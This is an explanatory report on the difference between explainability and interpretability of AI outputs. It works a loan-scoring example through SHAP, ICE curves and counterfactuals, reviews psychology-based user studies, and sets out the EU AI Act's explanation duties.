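# Explainability and interpretability: how users' knowledge decides whether they understand explained AI output

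## Background: explanations, readers and a loan example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways of describing how an AI system reached an output and studies what people make of those descriptions. Much of the work concerns models that turn a few facts about a person into a score or a category, such as the risk that a borrower will default or that a patient has diabetes. Reading such a model's internals rarely helps people understand its output, because even a small model can have hundreds of weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a small neural network, trained to predict law students' grades from three inputs, that had 941. Developers therefore attach an explanation to the output, usually a chart or a short sentence.

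An explanation can describe the computation correctly and still leave a person with a false belief. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about three explanations of a credit decision. The participants generally understood what each explanation displayed, but when they looked for something it did not contain, they often filled the gap with a plausible guess without noticing. Explainability, meaning whether anyone can accurately describe the process that produced an output, is therefore different from interpretability, meaning whether a given person can draw the right meaning from that output for the decision at hand. Many researchers use the two words interchangeably, including Miller (2018) in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller calls the person who receives an explanation the explainee. This report uses the plainer word "reader"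 for anyone who receives an AI output and its explanation, whatever their role.

### One loan decision, explained three ways

A hypothetical lender scores applications with a model and approves those that reach 50, which is also the average score among past applicants. The model uses three inputs: the applicant's on-time payment rate, number of open loans and length of credit history. The model is additive, meaning that each input adds or subtracts points separately and the score is the sum. One applicant, with five open loans, scores 31, and the lender turns her down.

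A *feature attribution* lists how much each input raised or lowered her score compared with the average. Her payment rate contributes −15, her open loans −8 and the length of her history +4. Adding these to the average score of 50 gives her score of 31.

An *ICE curve* (individual conditional expectation) shows how her score changes as one input varies and the rest of her record stays fixed. With two open loans, the number of loans contributes +3 and her score would be 42. With five, it contributes −8 and her score would be 31. With eight, it contributes −14 and her score would be 25.

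A *counterfactual explanation* describes changes that would have led to a different result. In the loan example, she would have scored 50 if she had closed three of her loans and had a longer credit history. Closing three loans would have moved the contribution from her number of loans from −8 to +3, a gain of 11, and the longer history would have added another 8.

All three are accurate, but they answer different questions. Xuan and colleagues used the same three forms in their interviews to explain a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit.

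### How SHAP arrives at the contributions

Numbers like −15, −8 and +4 often come from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It rests on a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game fairly among players who cooperated. For a prediction, the inputs are the players. The amount to divide is the gap between this applicant's score and the average, which here is −19. The rule is:

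$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In this formula, $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves $i$ out. $v(S)$ is the average score the model returns when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the remaining inputs take values from past applicants. The square bracket is the change in that average when input $i$ joins the group, and the fraction is the weight given to that change. In the textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, Christoph Molnar describes the inputs as entering a room in random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when it enters.

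The applicant's open loans can join four different groups.

| Inputs already in the group | Score without open loans | Score with open loans | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 42 | −8 | 1/3 |
| Payment rate | 35 | 27 | −8 | 1/6 |
| Credit history | 54 | 46 | −8 | 1/6 |
| Payment rate and credit history | 39 | 31 | −8 | 1/3 |

The difference is −8 in every row and the weights sum to 1, so the contribution is −8. Any additive model behaves this way. Write the model as $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, where $f_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for input $j$. Then

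$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j\notin S}E[f_j(X_j)]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over past applicants. Subtracting $v(S)$ from $v(S\cup\{i\})$ cancels every term except the two for input $i$:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=f_i(x_i)-E[f_i(X_i)]$$

The group $S$ no longer appears, and the weights sum to 1, so the Shapley value is $\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-E[f_i(X_i)]$, the input's effect minus its average effect. If the model is also linear, so that $f_i(x_i)=\beta_i x_i$, the contribution becomes $\beta_i(x_i-E[X_i])$. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, derive this last form for linear models with statistically independent inputs.

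Real inputs are seldom independent. For example, people who pay late may well hold more loans. Whether the result for additive models still holds then depends on which of two methods, both called SHAP, the analyst uses to fill in the missing inputs. If the analyst draws them from all past applicants, as in the definition of $v(S)$ above, the result holds however strongly the inputs depend on each other, as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) showed in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. If the analyst draws them only from applicants who share the known values, learning that someone pays late raises the expected number of loans, so part of the effect of the loans moves into the contribution for the payment rate.

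An explanation also depends on the comparison group. Molnar explains a model's prediction of a penguin's sex, first by comparing the penguin with penguins of all species and then only with its own. The prediction is the same both times, but body weight becomes the main reason for it in the second comparison. The loan applicant's −15 is relative to this lender's past applicants, and a lender whose past applicants were less punctual would get a number closer to zero from the same model.

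Lundberg and Lee argue for this rule over others by proving that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they require. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when a change to the model makes that input matter more.

Even with this proof, Shapley values are more informative for some models than for others. When inputs interact, the difference in the square bracket changes from group to group, and the Shapley value averages those differences. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the extreme case of a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and each averages zero. Every input then receives an equal share of the prediction, whatever its own value, so the contributions still add up but do not distinguish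 one input from another.

The other difficulty is computation. Three inputs form eight groups, while the 23 inputs in the credit dataset that Xuan and colleagues drew on would form more than eight million. Their own model used only six of those inputs. Most software estimates Shapley values by sampling, or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses when exact values are feasible to compute. The computation is quick for an additive model that outputs a score and consists of smooth curves, but intractable under standard assumptions for neural networks. It is also generally intractable for an additive model that outputs only yes or no, because the cut-off makes the output no longer additive. With many inputs, then, exact contributions to the score of 31 would be far easier to compute than exact contributions to the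 refusal.

A common alternative is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME generates many altered versions of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting versions close to the original most heavily, and presents the linear model's weights as the explanation.

SHAP values do not describe how the model behaves near the case, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out, though they are easy to mistake for such a description. Molnar warns that a positive Shapley value does not mean that raising the input would raise the prediction. In the loan model, for example, an applicant with two open loans would see +3 beside that input, but going up to five loans would lower her score by 11 points.

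### How to compute an ICE curve

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE curves. To draw one for the loan applicant, we replace the number of open loans in her record with each value that occurs in the data, run the model each time and plot the scores. Her raw curve runs through 42, 31 and 25. Subtracting 39, the average score plus her other two contributions, gives +3, −8 and −14.

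The −8 on the curve matches the −8 in the attribution because the model is additive. An applicant with an average payment record and history would have a curve through 53, 42 and 36, the same shape 11 points higher. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved that in boosted trees, which sum many small decision trees, the SHAP values of an input that does not interact with the others differ from any ICE curve for it only by a constant. Two people with the same value for that input therefore get the same contribution from it. Mayer then fitted a model to data on workers' compensation claims, making two inputs additive and letting the rest interact. The SHAP values of the two additive inputs lay exactly parallel to the average curve, while those of the interacting inputs scattered around it.

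When inputs interact, each person needs their own curve. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which an input lowers the outcome for about half the cases and raises it for the other half. The individual curves sloped steeply up or down, but their average, known as a partial dependence plot, was nearly flat, as if the input had no effect.

### How to find a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that certain inputs had certain values, and that with other values, and everything else constant, the model would have returned a different score. Finding one is a search. The analyst leaves the model alone and looks for an altered record $x'$ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

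$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $y'$ is the target score, 50 in the loan example, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the altered record and the real one. The first term is large when the altered record's score is far from the target, and the second is large when the altered record differs a lot from the applicant's actual situation. The analyst raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target.

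The explanation depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change to each input by how much that input typically varies from person to person, then adding up the results, so that one loan and one year of history become comparable. This measure tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. For one law student, only the admission test score had to change, from 39.0 to 34.0, to reach an average prediction. An earlier attempt with plain squared distances proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, so the researchers had to restrict the search to real categories.

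There is usually more than one answer. Closing three loans would bring the applicant only to 42, and the longer history alone only to 39, so she would need both to reach 50. A better payment rate, contributing +4 instead of −15, would also get her to 50 with no other change. Which option is closest depends on the distance measure, and the closest may not be the most useful, since nobody can lengthen a credit history by next month. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several. Their method treats the inputs as independent, so if closing her oldest loan shortened the applicant's recorded history, she could follow the advice and still fall short of 50.

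### Who reads the explanation, and what they must decide

Four people might look at the applicant's result, and each has a different decision to make.

The developer has to decide whether the model is fit to use and what to repair. Accuracy alone can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of the test posts. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows that the accuracy will not carry over to other text and knows what to remove from the data.

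The loan officer decides whether to follow or override the score in one case. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and the officer's problem is whether to trust a prediction. An officer who knows that the late payments date from a hospital stay can use the −15 to judge how far the score misrepresents this applicant.

Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the applicant: to understand why the lender refused, to contest the refusal and to learn what to change. To contest it, she may only need to check a fact. If one of the five loans belongs to somebody with a similar name, she can find the mistake because she knows from the explanation to check the loans.

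An auditor, working for a regulator or the lender, decides whether the model treats people acceptably across many cases. Explanations of single decisions can help the auditor find problems to investigate. In the law school data, the counterfactuals for the Black students changed their race to white and also changed their test scores, while those for the white students did not change race. This showed that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues note that this dependence does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

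The developer usually writes the explanation for the other three. Miller argues that this works poorly because the people who understand a model best are bad judges of what helps a lay reader. Miller finds from research in philosophy and psychology that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, that they expect one or two causes, not all of them, and that a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. The applicant asks why she got 31 and not 50. The officer may want to know why she scored lower than the customer approved an hour ago, which a comparison with the average applicant does not directly answer.

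Each reader comes away with a *mental model*, a set of beliefs about how the system works and when it is right or wrong. Suppose the applicant divides −8 by five and concludes that every loan subtracts 1.6 points. Her mental model is wrong even though the attribution is correct, because going from two loans to five subtracts 11 points, and going from five to eight subtracts another 6.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. The three explanations of the loan score are completely faithful. A LIME explanation may not be if the model is highly nonlinear even for inputs close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the mismatch and showing it to the user.

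*Reliance* means acting on the output, as an officer does by refusing the loan because of the 31. Trust is an attitude and is harder to define. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) defines it as believing that a model is accurate and being willing to rely on it for decisions about oneself and others. In the paper's studies of loan-approval models, with 818 non-experts in all, participants who better understood a biased model trusted it less, largely because they were more likely to perceive the bias.

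## Two aims: describing how an output arose and conveying what it means

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) argues that explainability and interpretability are separate requirements for an AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the work, which draws mostly on experimental psychology.

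We judge an explanation by comparing it with the implementation (the code, equations and fitted numbers), and an interpretation by asking whether it serves the system's purpose and connects with what the person wants and values.

### One output, two accounts

The NIST report gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The driver can act on the interpretation without knowing the explanation. The mechanic needs much more detail than the light provides, and gets it from a diagnostic code that means little to anyone without training on that make of car.

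In another example, a program recommends that a landlord reject an applicant. The program uses logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The explanation lists the weights and the applicant's values, calculates the probability that she will be a successful tenant and shows that it falls below the cut-off. An analyst who knows such equations might notice that her rental history made the largest difference, but the explanation need not include this. The interpretation is that she looks like a risk because she has no rental history. To understand this, she needs to know something about renting but not about machine learning. She can also see from it that her next step is to build up a rental history.

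In Broniatowski's medical example, a program estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's nose or throat infection is bacterial and recommends not prescribing antibiotics. The explanation only lists the symptoms, such as fever, cough and swollen lymph nodes, with their weights, and shows how they add up to 5–10%. The interpretation starts from what the doctor and patient care about. Antibiotics almost certainly will not help, they can have unpleasant side effects, and unnecessary prescriptions promote resistant bacteria that harm other people. The recommendation is the same, but the doctor now has reasons to weigh, and may still prescribe antibiotics as a precaution if the patient is unusually prone to bacterial infection.

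Broniatowski connects the two accounts through a ladder of descriptions that the engineer Jens Rasmussen devised for technical systems. For a lender's program, the top rung is its purpose, recommending loans. The lower rungs are, in order, the credit score, the neural network that produces it, the computation and the hardware. A person moves down the ladder by asking "how?" and up by asking "why?" The feature attribution shows the loan applicant how the model arrived at her 31, but not whether 31 is a near miss or why a lender should care about her open loans.

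### How people take meaning from numbers

The distinction draws on *fuzzy-trace theory*, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain how people remember and use information. Suppose someone deciding whether to go to the beach reads that a weather model gives a 6.13% chance of rain. According to the theory, she stores this information in several forms at once. One is a *verbatim representation*, her memory of the exact figure. Another is a *gist*, a simple meaning such as "essentially no chance of rain" or "some chance of rain".

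She encodes the gist in parallel with the verbatim figure rather than deriving it from the figure, so a more exact explanation of an AI output does not automatically improve understanding. Someone can remember 6.13% perfectly and attach the wrong meaning to it, or forget the number within a minute and keep the right meaning.

Gists differ in precision. The coarsest are categories, such as "some" and "none", and comparisons, such as "more" and "less", are somewhat finer. When people decide, they prefer the least precise representation that still separates their options. A loan officer who only has to approve or refuse can work with "below the cut-off". If the officer has time to review only one of two refused applicants by hand, and they scored 31 and 48, "below the cut-off" describes both, so the officer uses "closer to the cut-off" instead. Comparisons stop working when each applicant is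 better on a different measure, and the officer may then have to combine the exact figures using a formula.

A person can use a gist to make a decision only once they know which category is better. The person who settled on "essentially no chance" of rain goes to the beach because it is fun only when it is dry. A meteorologist might look at the same 6.13%, examine the model's equations and recognise an approaching cold front. The meteorologist would then consider rain a real possibility and interpret the number as "some chance".

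Broniatowski shows how much depends on background knowledge with programs that detect malicious behaviour online. One of them is right 26.7% of the time and another 52.4% of the time. A novice would rank the first below the second. A computer scientist would do the opposite, because there are only two possible answers. Anyone who swaps the program's labels turns every wrong answer into a right one, and the accuracy becomes

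$$1-0.267=0.733$$

or 73.3%. The program with 52.4% does hardly better than a coin toss. Its gist is "no accuracy", while the gist of 26.7% is "some accuracy".

To see this, the computer scientist has to know that the task has two classes. The comparison with a coin also requires the classes to be about equally common. If 90% of accounts were harmless, a program could score 90% by calling every account harmless, and 73.3% would look poor. The figure of 26.7% contains none of this information, even with more decimal places.

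Users also need background knowledge to interpret very good results. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. A student may take a precision of 100% as the best possible result, whereas an experienced modeller may find it suspiciously high and look for a mistake in the code.

Broniatowski regards SHAP and LIME, the attribution methods described earlier, as verbatim in this sense, because they give people more numbers that they still have to interpret. Someone who knows lending may take −15 beside the payment rate to mean "unreliable payer", while someone else sees only the number. People also differ in mathematical skill and in how much detail they like, so Broniatowski concludes that a designer always has to ask who is supposed to be able to interpret an output.

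### Other uses of the two words

Many researchers define the two terms differently. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or follows known structure in the subject. Examples are additive models and models in which increasing an input can only raise the prediction. The lender's additive model is therefore interpretable even if no applicant has ever understood a score. Rudin calls a black box explainable if someone later built a second model to explain it, so a neural network with LIME counts as explainable even if LIME describes it badly.

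Rudin wants people to use interpretable models when the stakes are high, partly because a second model built to explain the first must be wrong somewhere. If the second model always agreed with the first, it could replace it. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) adopts Rudin's usage but makes interpretability depend on how well a given person can understand a model's decisions by looking at the model alone.

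Leblanc also argues that even a model of this kind needs explaining. An equation does not show its counterfactuals or which training examples influenced it most. For example, the four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet look very different when plotted, but a regression fits nearly the same straight line to each. A person could understand that line perfectly without knowing which dataset it came from.

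Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition covers both of Broniatowski's aims with one word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that researchers use the word for several different things, including a model's transparency and the explanations people add later.

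Researchers in a large field often called mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a neural network carries out and where. In Broniatowski's terms, this is work on explainability, since it aims to describe the mechanism accurately, and its readers are mostly other researchers.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition for explainability, some reverse the order and some use the words interchangeably. Zhong proposes treating them as two sides of communication, called sense-reading and sense-giving. Interpretability, or sense-reading, is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something. Explainability, or sense-giving, is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable.

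In this scheme, an analyst first interprets the model and writes an explanation of it, and the recipient then interprets the explanation. Zhong therefore defines the interpretability of a model and the interpretability of an explanation separately. The lender's analyst can understand a model perfectly while the applicant is baffled by the letter about it. Zhong differs from Broniatowski mainly in treating an explanation as a message to a particular audience, whereas Broniatowski treats it as a description of a mechanism, regardless of audience.

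*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) discusses systems that explain themselves. Its running example is a smart coffee machine whose owner tries several times to order a coffee, gives up and later receives a message that the machine was being cleaned. The paper first defines an explanation as information that contributes to somebody's understanding in a given context, and later adds that the information must be provably correct and its contribution measurable.

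Under this stricter definition, an explanation must be true and must help people understand the output, so a correct attribution that confuses everyone does not count. The definition may be hard to satisfy in practice. Leue and colleagues concede that a model of a system's operating environment can never be completely correct. They illustrate their requirements with two invented traffic scenarios and do not measure anyone's understanding.

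### What turns on the choice of words

How interpretability is defined affects what counts as evidence for it. If it is a property of a model's form, a developer can establish it by counting the inputs and checking the shape of the curves, but if it depends on what a person understands from an output, the developer has to test people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that half of the papers claiming to offer human-interpretable methods had not validated them with humans.

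Simple models can also fail to help people when tested. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which a model with few inputs did not help people predict more accurately, and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes by giving them too much to look at.

A wrong assumption about what readers want can also misdirect a development team's work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes developers who assumed that clinicians wanted to see a system's inner workings, when the clinicians wanted to compare its output with their own assessments.

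A person can know completely how a mechanism works and still have an unanswered question about it. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) report in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* the computer scientist Ed Felten's observation that people may understand how an algorithm works and still ask how its workings fit a legal or moral code. Laws and standards use the words "explainability" and "interpretability" in other ways.

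Rudin's advice, however, can be restated in Broniatowski's vocabulary as a preference for models whose workings we can describe exactly, so that nobody has to rely on an approximation. One can accept this advice and still think that people need help with the meaning, since the applicant who misread her −8 as 1.6 points per loan had an exact account in front of her.

### Do the two come apart in users?

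Broniatowski's argument implies that people can understand how a system works without understanding its results, and vice versa. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, looked for this in a small experiment. They used four systems that teams of developers had built at a design event. Each let users load a dataset, generated machine-learning models automatically and let users choose among them. The researchers recruited 86 people with experience in data science or in subjects such as botany and counter-terrorism. Only 43 of them finished testing at least one system, and 38 of those also completed a questionnaire on skills and personality.

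Participants rated their agreement with statements about the system, and Gleaves and colleagues condensed the answers into 39 items. They then used factor analysis to group items whose ratings rose and fell together. They called one group interpretability, which included statements such as "The system's results make sense to me". They called another explainability, which included statements about seeing how the system made its predictions. The remaining groups concerned discovering new things and using the visualisations. Interpretability and explainability correlated at 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people who felt they knew how a system worked were only somewhat more likely to feel they knew what its results meant.

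Gleaves and colleagues expected interpretability ratings to rise with data-science expertise, numeracy and *need for cognition* (a liking for effortful thinking). People who did well on numeracy tests, and on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, did rate the systems as more interpretable. A one-point increase in their combined score went with an increase of 0.53 in the interpretability score. Self-rated data-science expertise did not predict interpretability, and neither did a group of traits that combined need for cognition with extraversion and conscientiousness. Nothing the researchers measured predicted explainability.

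With 39 items and 43 people, the study is too small to settle much, and the items could easily group differently in another sample. Even in this sample, one item, about being able to explain the reasoning behind the predictions, belonged to both groups. Gleaves and colleagues also call one of the four systems the strongest predictor of interpretability, although another system has a larger coefficient in their regression. Because all the ratings were self-reports, a participant who confidently misread the results would have scored high on interpretability.

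In a larger follow-up, *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) tested what people could do as well as what they felt. They asked 205 crowdworkers to use Information Tracer, a tool that reports how a web link spread across social media. Each person judged whether one of three links was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool calculates its figures, including how many interactions a link needs before it counts as having broken out on a platform. A randomly chosen group then read a text called "The Bottom Line", which said that a high breakout score might indicate a coordinated campaign and that most links score 1 or lower.

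The added meaning helped people tell the links apart. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that a link belonged to a campaign, from −3 to +3. On average, the clearly coordinated link scored 1.02 points higher than the clearly uncoordinated one among people who had only the first tutorial, and 2.02 points higher among those who also read "The Bottom Line". The overall effect was modest (p = 0.03), and no single link's average rating differed significantly between the two groups. The second group also had more to read, and the researchers could not measure how long people spent reading it.

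Ratings of the tool itself give the distinction less support. Ratings of interpretability and explainability correlated at 0.74, far more closely than in 2020. Adding "The Bottom Line" improved people's judgements but did not significantly raise either rating. The ratings do seem to carry some information, since people who rated the tool as more interpretable distinguished the links better.

Numeracy again predicted interpretability ratings but not explainability ratings. However, the two coefficients, 1.03 and 0.55, differ by less than the standard error of either one, so the study does not show that numeracy matters more for interpretability. These experiments support the claim that telling people what an output means works better than telling them how it arose. They give much weaker support to the claim that people experience the two as separate.

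*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, a 2025 slide deck by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, proposes a more demanding test with medical students, residents and senior physicians. The participants would decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to eight hypothetical emergency-room patients. Most would first read about one of two models, a logistic regression or a decision tree. They would get either a verbatim explanation, the gist from a computer scientist's perspective or the gist from a clinician's perspective. A control group would see no model, bringing the total to seven conditions.

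The patients are chosen so that the clinical guideline, the gist a physician would normally form, and the model's output sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. The conflicts should show which of the three a participant follows.

In their slides, Broniatowski and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.94 for the self-report scales, which means that answers within each scale are highly consistent. They point out that self-reports cannot reveal a misinterpretation, so they also plan to record whether participants endorse particular gists and whether their decisions agree with the model's. They predict that people will agree with a model more often when they can interpret it, but also that people with a poor grasp of the gist will defer to it even when it is wrong. Agreement alone may therefore not show that someone has understood the model. The slides contain no results for these predictions.

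### When the meaning loses touch with the mechanism

One worry about Broniatowski's position is that a clear interpretation may be false. "You have no rental history" is the right thing to tell the rejected tenant only if her rental history weighed heavily in the calculation. If the program rejected her because of her postcode, the sentence would be just as clear, but she might spend a year building up a rental history for nothing. Whoever writes the interpretation therefore needs to see the explanation, even if the tenant does not.

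Even when the mechanism is known, turning a number into a gist requires a judgment. In the antibiotics example, somebody decided that a 5–10% probability of bacterial illness makes the benefit of antibiotics "virtually nil". That may be fair for most patients, but for a patient with a weak immune system, the same probability could well count as "some risk". A doctor who hears only "virtually nil" cannot tell that somebody made this judgment.

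The Information Tracer experiment has a related weakness. The researchers used the tool's own statistics to classify links as coordinated or not, so participants did well by agreeing with the tool. If those statistics were poor signs of a coordinated campaign, people would have learned the tool's mistakes from "The Bottom Line".

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) raises the same concern about language models in medicine. Clinicians who mistake a model's plausible reasoning for a real justification may believe they understand the tool and may overlook evidence about the patient.

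Broniatowski answers that we already accept human experts' accounts of what a judgement means without knowing the mechanism behind it. Experts often cannot describe exactly how they reached a judgement, but they can say why it serves the goal, and other people can question them about it. Expert tennis players, for example, tend to justify their actions by the aims of the game, while novices concentrate on the mechanics of the stroke. Broniatowski proposes "grey-box" models that would similarly give a rationale in terms of the system's purpose, without a full account of its workings and without requiring blind trust. Broniatowski leaves open how far this can be automated and how much experts would need to curate. The comparison also depends on the models' outputs tending to turn out well, since that is largely why we give experts this latitude.

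*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports another reply, from a scholar named London, who compares AI tools with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing precisely how they work, because there is evidence that the drugs work. On this view, clinicians need to know that an AI tool can be wrong and, ideally, in which kinds of cases. That knowledge comes from measuring the tool's performance, not from explaining its outputs.

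Much depends on how people measure performance. Broniatowski recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose additive model of pneumonia patients associated asthma with lower risk. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A doctor told only the gist, "low risk", might have sent such a patient home.

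The researchers found the problem by looking at how the model used asthma, and they recognised it as a problem because they knew how hospitals treat the disease. Checking the model against more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because the predictions matched what had happened to patients who received intensive care. A trial of what happens when doctors act on the predictions could have revealed it, but it would have put patients at some risk. A doctor can reasonably work from a gist, as a driver can from a warning light, if someone competent has already examined how the model uses its inputs.

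## What laws and standards ask of explanations and of their readers

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act's duties about explanation apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used for credit scoring. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model has the duties of both.

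Five articles affect whether people can understand an output. Some concern the mechanism, some the output's meaning and some the reader's competence.

| Article | Duty | Concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | Competence | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers make systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output | Mostly meaning | December 2027 |
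| 14 | Providers design systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly | Meaning | December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers choose competent overseers and tell people when they use a high-risk system on them | Competence | December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployers explain a decision to the person it affects | Mechanism and meaning | August 2026, with some doubt |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market or in use when the duties start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August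 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an old model for years without meeting these duties.

### What the lender owes its loan officer

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of the articles on high-risk AI systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, the provider's instructions must also cover what the system can do to help explain its output and, separately, what deployers need to know to interpret that output.

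This is close to Broniatowski's distinction between explanation and interpretation. A provider that supplies a chart of SHAP values has dealt with the first item. To deal with the second, it might have to add that 50 is both the cut-off and the average, and that +3 beside two open loans does not mean a third loan would help.

Article 14 concerns the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, to interpret its output correctly and to override it. The article does not define a correct interpretation. It requires the provider to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an overseer's mistake does not by itself show that the provider broke the rule.

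Good design cannot make up for an overseer who knows nothing about lending. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect from the deployer. A chart that suits a bank with its own analysts may not suit a small lender.

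The loan officer may not count as an overseer. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center in Vienna wrote for an Austrian ministry, interprets Article 14 as requiring general supervision, not a detailed check of every decision. On that reading, a lender could assign oversight to one trained analyst. Training for the officers who handle individual applications would then depend on Article 4.

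Article 4 applies to AI systems at every level of risk, but it was weakened in July 2026. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know and the people on whom they use the system. The European Union made the change because it considered a strict duty unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small companies. With Article 26 postponed, however, Article 4 is the only one of the five that currently deals with the officer's competence.

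### What the lender owes the applicant

Once Article 26 applies, the lender must tell the applicant that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on her loan. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, also entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a loan officer made the final decision, as long as the officer based it on the score.

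Article 86 does not specify what a clear and meaningful explanation contains. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center recommends including the main reasons, how much each one counted, the applicant's own data, the most important effects on her and a rough account of how the model works. It also recommends that the company describe how much a human contributed and whether that person could have corrected the result. In the institute's view, the applicant has to be able to use the explanation, for example to challenge the decision.

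Following this advice, the lender could tell the applicant her score, the cut-off and how many points each input added or subtracted compared with the average applicant. It could also say that an officer reviewed the score and could have overruled it. This would be accurate and fairly clear, but she could still conclude that each loan lowers her score by 1.6 points.

She may have to wait until December 2027 to use the right. The amendment left Article 86's start date at 2 August 2026, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older models could also defeat her request, because its wording covers almost the whole Act. A lender with a very simple points table might argue that it does not use AI, and the institute notes that the legal line between an AI system and a simple algorithm is still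 unclear.

If the lender refuses the applicant automatically, she also has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of a credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and that the customer must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court added that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Article 86 does not mention.

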